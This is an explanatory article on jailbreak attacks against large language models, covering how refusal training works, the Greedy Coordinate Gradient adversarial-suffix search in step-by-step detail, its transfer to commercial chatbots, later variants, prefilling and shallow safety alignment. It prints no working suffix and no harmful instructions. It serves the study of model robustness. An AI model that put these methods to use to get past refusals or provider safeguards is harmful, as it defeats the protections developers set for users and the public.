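# Jailbreak attacks on large language models: how added suffixes and trigger tokens bypass refusal

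## What is a jailbreak, and what does it get past?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a large language model fulfil a request its developer trained it to refuse. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous amounts of text, some of it about weapons, drugs and fraud. Their developers then train them to refuse requests for help with such things. Early jailbreaks were mostly scenarios that people wrote by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then showed that a computer could automatically find a short string that works as a jailbreak when pasted after the request. Such a string is called an adversarial suffix, and it often looks like gibberish.

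An ordinary chatbot refuses the request "Tell me how to build a bomb." It may answer if the request is sent as "Tell me how to build a bomb. SUFFIX", where SUFFIX stands for a string that an attacker has found. The wording of the request is the same, and so are the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine what the model does. Explaining how a string of gibberish can have this effect requires looking at what the model receives and what a refusal consists of.

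### Tokens and the chat template

A language model works on numbers, so a program called the tokenizer first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In OpenAI's (2025) format guide for gpt-oss, a pair of models anyone can download, the sentence "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight tokens: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13, with 17 standing for each "2".

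Given such a list, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary that it comes next. Zou and colleagues write this as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$, the probability of token $x_{n+1}$ after the tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the list and runs the model again on the longer list. The probability of a whole reply of $H$ tokens is therefore a product:

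$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Any token in the user's message can therefore change the probability of the first word of the reply, and that first word changes the probabilities of all the words after it.

Chat models, like other language models, just "continue a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the guide to a widely used software library for running models. Formatting turns that sequence into a conversation. Before the bomb request reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed marker tokens that separate the system's, the user's and the model's text. The first marker opens the system's part, which contains the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions (to be helpful and harmless, say). A second marker opens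 the user's turn, which contains "Tell me how to build a bomb." The last marker opens the model's turn, and whatever the model adds after it is the reply. If the software leaves out the last marker, Hugging Face warns, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The markers that begin and end messages are tokens in the same vocabulary as the words. In gpt-oss, token 200006 begins a message and token 200007 ends it. A chatbot user controls only the text inside the user's turn, and a suffix goes at the end of that text, just before the reply begins.

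Developers also want the role markers to determine how much authority a message has. In gpt-oss, OpenAI ranks the system role highest, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool. The developer message holds what most people call the system prompt. But a model has to learn this ranking from examples, and it does so imperfectly. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which moving instructions from one role to another often left the output unchanged.

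### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model practises predicting the next token on a huge body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it has not yet been taught to decline requests. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the effect of the later stages using Olmo 3 7B, a small open model whose makers released versions from each stage. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests for testing refusal, the base model's answers were harmful 39.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the finished chat model.

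The first of those later stages is usually supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. Developers collect requests $x$ with good replies $y$ and adjust the weights $\theta$ to make each token of the good reply more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

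where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for the next token $y_t$. In most examples $y$ is an ordinary helpful answer. In a few, $x$ resembles the bomb request and $y$ is a polite refusal. There is no term for harm anywhere in the formula, and "I can't help with that" is one more text to imitate. It doesn't take many such texts either. If about 5% of the examples are refusals, the same paper reports from earlier work, the model often replies safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The harmless examples have to be there too, since a model that refuses everything is safe and useless. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of how training methods shape refusal, mixed 16,000 harmless prompts with 4,000 from a safety dataset.

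Developers next train the model on feedback. In one common method, they take two replies to the same request, mark one as better, and train the model to make that reply more likely relative to the other. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of building a small model, describes safety pairs in which the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected reply is one the model gave on its own. The developers tried refusals written by people, then refusals the model produced under a special system prompt, and kept the second kind.

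Another method, reinforcement learning, has the model write replies, scores them, and makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores can come from people or from another model. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains how the company changed its scoring for GPT-5. Earlier models had learned either to comply fully or to refuse. GPT-5's scoring penalises replies that break the company's policies, with larger penalties for worse breaches, and rewards the remaining replies for being helpful. The model can therefore give a cautious, partial answer to a doubtful question. The training still favours refusing a plain request for help building a bomb.

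These stages make refusing tokens very probable, and complying tokens improbable, after requests like the ones in the training examples. They don't add code that checks for requests about bombs and stops the program. The chemistry the model learned in pretraining is still in its weights. Zou and colleagues described this kind of training as after-the-fact "repair" of models that are already capable of producing harmful content.

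Repeating a request can reveal the model's leftover tendency to comply. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, without using any jailbreak. With one reply per request, none of their three judging methods found a success. They then made each request 100 times, at their software's default randomness setting, and a judge model rated at least one reply as harmful for half the requests. They call this "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". The 50% figure is probably too high, because some replies were incoherent or off the subject, and a fallible judge had 100 chances per request to wrongly label a reply as harmful. But even a much lower figure would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the model refuses according to a fixed rule.

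A model's tendency to refuse also changes when developers train it for something else. In the Olmo models that Latif and colleagues tested, the share of harmful responses was 3.0% after training on example answers, rose during preference training, and then fell to 3.9%. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that models became less likely to refuse during reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. The size of the drop depended on the data used in the last part of their pretraining.

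### The layers of a deployed product

Someone who types the bomb request into a commercial chatbot has to get past other safeguards as well as the model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says it works "across multiple layers", from writing policies and shaping the model's training to enforcement in real time. In products like this, four of the layers stand between a user and an answer.

The model's own refusal behavior is stored in its weights, so every copy of the weights includes it. The system prompt can tell the model to decline certain subjects, but it is text in the same token sequence as the user's message, so it works only as well as the model has learned to follow it. Safeguard classifiers are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block what looks harmful. The fourth layer is the account, which the provider can ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports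 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, and Anthropic had counted 1.45 million in the previous six months. Those totals cover all kinds of violations, including use from unsupported regions, so they don't measure jailbreaking. The layers can also work together. For example, OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more broadly for users flagged as potentially high risk.

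An added string acts on the first layer, where the attacker uses it to move the chat model's next-token probabilities away from refusal. The string also has to outweigh the system prompt, which is in the same list of tokens. A classifier has its own weights, so there is no particular reason to expect a suffix that works on the chat model to work on the classifier too. If the chat model does begin to write out bomb instructions, a classifier on the output can still cut them off. Attackers can also target the classifiers, but that is a separate and harder task. Bans are based on what the provider has noticed about an account, and a string in one message doesn't erase that.

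A person who downloads an open-weight model gets only the first layer. They can write the system prompt themselves, and no provider monitors what they do. Much of the published research measures bare models like this. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, expect whole systems with guardrails to resist attacks better than the models inside them. An attack's success rate against a bare model is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work on a company's website.

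### Prompt injection and fine-tuning

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions to send the user's files to a stranger. With the bomb request, the user is the attacker and is trying to get past the developer's policy. Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", distinguishes the two by whether an application joins text it trusts to text it doesn't. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his test: "if there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection". The distinction is a little blurred in practice. Ye and colleagues, for example, count a chat message that imitates a system prompt as an injection even when the user wrote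 it.

Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals differs from a jailbreak because it produces a new model. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, and it may then answer the plain bomb request with no suffix. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so the next person who sends the request without SUFFIX is using the same model as before.

### White-box and black-box access

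In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights. They can run the model on their own machine, read the exact probability of any reply, and calculate which changes to the input would raise it. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Zou and colleagues' search method needs white-box access to some model, but not necessarily the one under attack, because suffixes found on open models sometimes work on closed ones.

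### Attack success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the attack success rate as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting the unwanted behaviour. Researchers usually count by request. Nguyen and colleagues write the common version, for $n$ harmful requests and up to $K$ replies to each, as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

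Here $q_i$ is a request, $y_{it}$ is the reply on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success. The bomb request counts as jailbroken if the judge returns 1 for any of its $K$ replies.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt works with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, even though the attack itself hasn't improved. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing success rates based on different numbers of attempts to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

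An attack's success rate also needs a baseline, because models sometimes answer harmful requests without an attack. Across eight open-weight models, Maple and colleagues found unsafe replies to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of requests containing a known jailbreak. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies when attacked. They may have learned to recognise jailbreaks by their form, or they may not have understood the altered requests.

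The reported success rate also depends on how replies are judged. The crudest method searches each reply for stock refusal phrases and records a success if it finds none. When Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, this method gave a success rate of 96.0%. A judge model that rated how specific and convincing the replies were gave 2.7%. Many of the recorded successes were false. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed had only translated the request back into English. The gap was smaller for suffixes, but still wide. In their own run of the suffix search against Vicuna-7B, an open model, the success rate was 90% by phrase matching and 34% by the judge model.

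## How does a computer search find a suffix that stops a model refusing?

The search that Nguyen and colleagues reran on Vicuna-7B is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with a meaningless string and changes one token at a time to make the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreement. The ideas behind it go back to 2017. Researchers had used them to fool text classifiers and to find out what information language models contain, but in mid-2023 existing methods still couldn't reliably bypass a chatbot's refusal training.

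### Estimating what a swap will do

An attacker trying to fool an image classifier can make each pixel slightly lighter or darker and keep going in whichever direction helps. Text can't be adjusted gradually this way, because one token can only be replaced by another. The direct way to learn what a replacement would do is to run the model with it, but each position has tens of thousands of possible tokens, so testing them all takes too long.

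Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to estimate the effect of every swap at once. Their target was a classifier that sorted news stories by topic, reading them character by character. Such a program represents each character as a list of numbers as long as the alphabet, with a 1 in that character's place and 0 everywhere else. Values between 0 and 1 don't correspond to any text, but the program's arithmetic works on them all the same. An attacker can therefore calculate how fast the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) would change if each number in the list moved a little. These rates of change make up the gradient. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ takes one number from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

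$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_b - g_a$$

where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradient's entries for the two characters. One forward run of the classifier and one backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradient, give this estimate for every character at every position.

Changing one letter of the word "mood" in a story about Soweto made the classifier label it science and technology instead of world news, with 95% confidence. When the attack could change up to a tenth of a story's characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories. Changing whole words was harder, because a swap such as "good" for "bad" in a film review changes the correct answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only swaps between near-synonyms, and fooled a review classifier in only 41 cases, 2% of those they tried. A jailbreak suffix doesn't need this restriction, because it leaves the harmful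 request in front of it intact. No string added after the request should make the model answer it, so any string that does counts as a success, even if it is gibberish.

### Triggers and automatic prompts

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a single string that would work on any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, used it to pick replacement tokens for a short trigger phrase, and repeated this until the phrase stopped improving. Adding three odd words to the start of positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

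They also attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator. A nonsensical six-token trigger made it produce an explicitly racist statement in 63 of 100 samples. The same trigger worked 58% of the time on a version of GPT-2 three times the size, which the search had never used. This looks a lot like the suffix attacks of 2023, because a computer found a nonsense string that worked in front of many inputs and carried over to another model. But GPT-2 had no refusal training for the trigger to overcome.

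The next step came from research into what language models learn in pretraining, not from work on attacks. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) suspected that handwritten prompts brought out only part of what models had learned, so they used a program to search for extra tokens that would make a model more likely to give the right answer. With the tokens it found, which made no sense to a reader, a model called RoBERTa judged whether film reviews were positive with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% with a handwritten prompt.

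The estimate $g_b - g_a$ is accurate for tiny changes, but swapping one token for another is a big change. AutoPrompt therefore picks one position and uses the gradient only to shortlist promising tokens for it. It then runs the model with each of them and keeps the one that does best.

### Why earlier searches failed on chatbots

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two of the strongest methods of the time, ARCA and GBDA, on chat models. ARCA refines AutoPrompt, and GBDA treats each token as an adjustable mixture of many tokens during the search. Each method could choose up to 30 tokens in the user's message to make the model emit a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. ARCA's best success rate on GPT-2 was 84%. On Vicuna, a chat model with some safety training, the best rates were 8% for ARCA and 1% for GBDA.

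To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the searches were poor, Carlini and colleagues built puzzles that they knew had answers. They fed GPT-2 huge numbers of token sequences until some made it produce a very unlikely next token, then tested whether ARCA and GBDA could find any sequence with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of these puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Since both methods failed on most puzzles known to have answers, their failure to find an attack on a chatbot doesn't show that none exists. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would break text-only chatbots too. Zou's paper, which Carlini and Nasr co-wrote, appeared a month later.

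### What GCG minimises

The input to the model is a list of tokens $x_{1:n}$ containing the chat template, the system prompt, the request and the suffix. GCG can change only the suffix. The attacker also writes down a target $x^\star$, the affirmative opening that the reply should have. For the bomb request it is "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". The loss is the negative log probability of that opening:

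$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

If the model is certain to begin with the target, the probability is 1 and the loss is 0. The loss rises as the target becomes less likely. The probability of the target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum with one term per token, and a very improbable first token can account for most of it.

The target stops after the opening because the attacker doesn't have the bomb instructions, and there are many ways to word them, some of which the model is more likely to produce than others. A model that has started with an affirmative opening usually goes on to answer anyway because of how developers train refusals.

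The target repeats the request because a suffix can make the model say "Sure" without making it comply. Zou and colleagues point out that a suffix amounting to "Nevermind, tell me a joke" would make "Sure" a very likely first word, but a joke would follow. "Here is how to build a bomb" is unlikely to follow a request for a joke, so with the longer target, a suffix that changes the subject gets a high loss and the search drops it.

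### One step of the search

Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens and 500 steps. In each step the program does the following:

1. It runs the model on the current input and computes the gradient of the loss for every position in the suffix.
2. For each position it shortlists the 256 tokens whose gradient entries promise the largest drop in the loss.
3. It makes 512 candidate suffixes. Each one is a copy of the current suffix in which a random position holds a random token from that position's shortlist.
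4. It runs the model on all 512 candidates, computes the exact loss of each, and makes the best one the new current suffix.

With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to change one token of the suffix. The program uses the gradient to narrow these to 5,120 and tests 512 of them. The method is "greedy" because it takes the best candidate without planning ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. As written, the algorithm makes the best of the tested changes even when they all raise the loss, so the suffix can get worse for a while.

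GCG differs from AutoPrompt in one respect, which Zou and colleagues call a "seemingly minor change". AutoPrompt chooses a position first and runs all its tests there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over every position.

A toy example with made-up numbers illustrates the loop. Suppose the suffix has three tokens, represented by the placeholders [A] [B] [C], and the target is "Sure" followed by "here". At the start, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02 as the first token, and "here" a probability of 0.5 after "Sure".

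| Suffix | Probability of "Sure" | Probability of "here" after "Sure" | Probability of the opening | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [A] [B] [C] | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| [A] [K] [C] | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| [A] [K] [Q] | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.2 |

In the first step, the gradient might rank token [M] as the best replacement for [B] and [K] as the second best. The exact loss turns out to be 5.1 with [M], which is worse than before, and 1.8 with [K]. GCG therefore picks [K], whereas HotFlip's rule of following the gradient estimate would have picked [M]. In the second step, GCG replaces [C] with [Q], and the loss falls to 0.2.

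After the first swap, the chatbot would probably still refuse. "Sure" has a probability of only 0.2, and if the first word of a refusal has 0.7, software that always picks the most likely token will pick the refusal. The second swap makes "Sure" more likely than the refusal. The earlier drop in loss from 4.6 to 1.8 was still useful because it guided the search while the visible reply stayed the same. An attacker who could see only whether the model refused would have seen no progress.

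Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form $32{,}000^{20}$ strings, or about $10^{90}$, but a full run tests only 512 × 500 = 256,000 candidates. A search this small would be very unlikely to succeed if only one string worked, so a great many suffixes must work, and the gradient must lead to some of them. Wallace and colleagues concluded in 2019 that multiple effective triggers exist, because their trigger search ended with similar losses when they restarted it from different random strings.

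### One suffix for many requests

A suffix that works for one request may owe its success to that request's wording. To get a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues gave each of several requests $x^{(j)}$ its own target and added up the losses:

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}_j\left(x^{(j)} \,\|\, s\right)$$

Here $s$ is the shared suffix, and the double bar means it comes after the request. The program uses the summed gradients to shortlist token swaps and the summed exact losses to choose one. Suppose a swap lowers the loss on the bomb request by 2 but raises it on a request for a phishing email by 3. The total goes up by 1, so the program would choose a swap that lowers both a little instead. Over hundreds of steps, this favours tokens whose effect doesn't depend on what the user asks for.

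Two details improve the search. Before adding the gradients together, the program limits each to the same maximum size so that no single request dominates. It also starts with one request and adds the next only once the suffix works on all those so far. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimising for all the requests at once.

The same sum can include several models. Their gradients can be added directly only if the models share a tokenizer, because each gradient entry must refer to the same token in every model. Two sizes of Vicuna share one, so Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on both together, using 25 requests. For one further suffix, they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model.

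Finding a universal suffix requires a model's weights and a good deal of computing, but the finder can then pass the string on to anyone, as Wallace and colleagues noted about triggers. People who have neither the weights nor the computing power can therefore also carry out the attack.

### What the search achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues built a test set called AdvBench to measure how well these attacks work, and many later studies have reused it. The first part has 500 harmful strings, 16 tokens long on average, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. The second part has 500 harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply.

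Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, a method that adjusts the numbers that stand for each token inside the model and then rounds them to the nearest real tokens. The table gives white-box success rates in per cent. For exact strings, each method searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 strings. For unseen requests, each method searched for one suffix using 25 requests, and the researchers then tried that suffix on 100 others.

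| Method | Vicuna-7B, exact strings | Vicuna-7B, unseen requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact strings | Llama-2-7B-Chat, unseen requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 98 | 3 | 35 |
| GCG | 88 | 98 | 57 | 84 |

GCG and AutoPrompt both succeeded on 98% of unseen requests against Vicuna-7B. AutoPrompt, a three-year-old tool for studying what models know, needed only an affirmative opening as its target and several requests to optimise over. The choice of target therefore deserves a good part of the credit usually given to the search. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's chat model, testing every position made a big difference, and GCG succeeded on 84% of unseen requests while AutoPrompt succeeded on 35%. GCG had a similar lead on both models when the goal was to make them produce exact strings. Methods that searched through values in between actual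 tokens failed in almost every test.

When GCG searched for a separate suffix for each request on Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 56% of the requests. Surprisingly, a shared suffix did better, working on 88% of the 25 requests used to find it and 84% of the new ones. Perhaps a suffix that fits a single request too closely produces the opening of a compliant answer without making the model continue, but the success rates alone aren't enough to tell.

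These rates also count any "reasonable attempt" as a success, even one without correct or usable instructions. In Nguyen and colleagues' rerun, the success rate was much lower under a stricter judge.

### Transfer to commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues drew attention for their results on models whose weights they didn't have. They tested their suffixes with 388 new requests on five commercial models of the time. The success rates are again in per cent.

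| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix found on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Success with any of the suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

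The second row shows the result of simply instructing the model to begin with the words the search aims for. This has little success, so the suffixes do more than pass on that instruction.

The last row has the figures people usually quote, and it combines several attempts at each request. A request counts as a success if any of the three short suffixes works, or if the long one made by joining them does. For PaLM-2, Google's model, Zou and colleagues also checked eight replies for each suffix, so the 66.0% allows up to 32 replies per request. The best single suffix reached 36.1% on PaLM-2 and 34.5% on GPT-4. On GPT-4, the joined suffix did worse than the short ones because the model often failed to interpret the input and replied with a request for clarification.

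However, the table leaves out what a little human help could add. One of the researchers reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, taking at most 30 seconds on each and keeping the same suffix, and got nearly all of them to work.

The attack's 2.1% success rate on Claude 2 may partly reflect a filter, since Claude's chat website seemed to screen the input and often returned nothing. The high rate on GPT-3.5 is probably due to weaknesses it shares with Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

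Longer searches didn't always produce suffixes that worked better on other models. During the first half of a run, the loss on Vicuna and Guanaco fell and success on the commercial models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and success on the commercial models began to fall, which suggests that the suffix was overfitting to the models used in the search.

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing and expected their example strings to stop working. The table covers products from 2023 and does not show how well a suffix would work on a commercial chatbot today.

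### What later methods changed

Many of GCG's successors make the search faster. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tracked the loss of each target token and found that the first was the main obstacle. GCG's loss gives every target token the same weight, so progress on easy later tokens can hide a lack of progress on the first. Their method first searches for a suffix that makes "Sure" likely after any request, then uses that suffix to start a search for the full target. With the same total of 500 steps, success on Llama-2 rose from 19.5% with ordinary GCG to 39.0%. The 19.5% is far below the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for GCG on the same model, probably because Liu, Xie and colleagues used a different set of requests and a trained classifier as the judge.

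*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a simple linear formula that predicts the gradient from numbers the model has already computed in its forward pass. The exact tests are unchanged. When each step runs 512 of them, the backward pass is a small part of the computation, so this method should help most in searches that test fewer candidates. In *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), the program runs several short searches and continues the most promising ones, so a bad start matters less.

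Other methods make the suffix more readable or generate it without a new search. GCG's gibberish is easy for a person or a program to spot. In 2020, *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* had already produced triggers for classifiers that read like ordinary text. The jailbreak method COLD-Attack pursues the same aim against chatbots by adding a fluency term to the loss, so the search must find a suffix that both reads fluently and stops the model refusing. AmpleGCG trains a language model on suffixes that GCG has found, and that model then writes new ones. Most of the computation happens at the start, since generating text takes much less computation than running a new search for every suffix.

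The extra tokens can also go before the request. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG on five open models of about seven billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), putting the tokens either before or after the request. Neither position was better overall. Tokens in front succeeded more often on Qwen2.5, with 60% against 45% for tokens at the end, and less often on Mistral, with 71% against 94%. They also tried each string in both positions and counted a success if either worked, which raised the rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99% for strings optimised to go in front. Part of that gain comes from having a second attempt. Results were very uneven when suffixes found on one model were tried on another. Suffixes from the other four models succeeded on 52% to 73% of requests when used on Vicuna, and on none when used on Llama-2.

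It is hard to tell which of the many variants are real improvements, particularly when each study picks its own requests, judge and number of steps. *Claudini* (2026) compared 33 methods, from Wallace and colleagues' trigger search to methods from 2026, using equal computing budgets. The task was to make five open models output ten random tokens, which tests the search itself rather than tricks specific to jailbreaking. Nine of the methods had such tricks, and *Claudini* removed or replaced them in seven.

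GCG came eighth, with an average loss of 4.43. The best entry, a variant of a successor called I-GCG, reached 3.23, while AutoPrompt's loss was 9.24. After a program automatically tuned the settings of the leading methods, GCG's loss fell to 3.26, almost level with the best untuned successor. Tuning also helped the successors, and I-GCG's loss fell to 2.51. Methods have therefore improved since 2023, but when a new one beats GCG at GCG's default settings, much of its lead may come from the settings. The two best optimisers written by AI agents averaged 1.85, though not every agent-written optimiser beat the tuned I-GCG. The test understates how well methods built for refusals work. Liu and colleagues' approach scored worse than plain GCG, as might be expected when the first token of the target is no harder than the rest.

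The 2023 algorithm is still a standard reference. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (November 2026) describes the same loop of gradients, random swaps and exact tests.

GCG has succeeded much less often on a newer model. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three open models and had GPT-4o judge the replies. On AdvBench requests, it succeeded 62.6% of the time on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on a Llama model with one billion, and 4.0% on gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's model with 20 billion. It succeeded more often on gpt-oss-20b when the requests were for harmful code, at 12.3%. Counting every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave higher rates for the two small models, 93.3% for Qwen and 68.7% for Llama.

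Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack this way. But the three models come from different companies and had different safety training, so the data can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences. The newest model also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so whether it complies may not be decided at the target opening. The search was also small. It tried 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, or 20,000 in total, which is a thirteenth of the number Zou and colleagues used on models a third of the size. With a larger search, *Claudini* recorded a 48% success rate for I-GCG against gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a model of the same size that OpenAI built to classify content. Attacking a classifier is a different task from getting a chatbot to answer, but the result makes size alone an unlikely explanation for the 4%.

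## Why do the first few words of a reply decide whether a model refuses?

GCG's loss covers only the opening of a reply, such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb", and the model then writes the rest. This works because refusal training changed early chat models mainly in how they begin a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) called this "shallow safety alignment". Once such a model has started to comply, it continues much as it would have without refusal training.

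### Where training changed the model

Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of the replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma, a Google model of similar size, began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

The Llama-2 base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, and with just "I apologize" it fell to 14.4%. The base model had seen many refusals in ordinary text and could continue one. A developer can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

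To find out whether developers' training had done only that, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model token by token. They first collected a harmful answer $y$ to each request $x$ from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5. At every position $k$, both models read the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, then predicted the next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two predictions are:

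$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $D_k$ is 0 if the models agree exactly. In a made-up example, the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.98 as the first word and the base model gives it 0.10. If we group all other words together, the divergence is about 2.2. If the chat model gives some word a probability of 0.60 twenty tokens later and the base model gives it 0.55, the same calculation gives about 0.005.

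For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence from the base model was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Some decline would probably occur anyway, because later words in a text are easier to predict, which leaves two models less room to differ. But a model likely to stop and refuse partway through a harmful answer would also differ sharply from its base model at those later tokens, and these models didn't.

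Ordinary safety tests can't detect the problem. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training pushes the first factor close to 0, the product is close to 0 even if the second factor is still 1, so a tester who sends plain requests sees only refusals.

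### Writing the first words for the model

Prefilling tests the second factor directly. Whoever runs the model writes the first tokens of its reply and lets it continue. Without prefilling, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered almost none of the harmful requests. With the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer in place, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. Longer prefills raised that rate only to 51.5% with 10 tokens and 57.0% with 40.

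Shallow training also helps explain why asking the same question many times can work. If refusal depends only on the first words, one unlikely word drawn at random can be enough to avoid it. Shallow training also helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The updates changed its predictions most for the first few tokens. They then repeated the full fine-tuning attack with a penalty on changes to the model's predictions, strongest for the first five tokens. The final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is good evidence that the opening controls the outcome, because the penalty left the model fairly free to change its predictions for later tokens.

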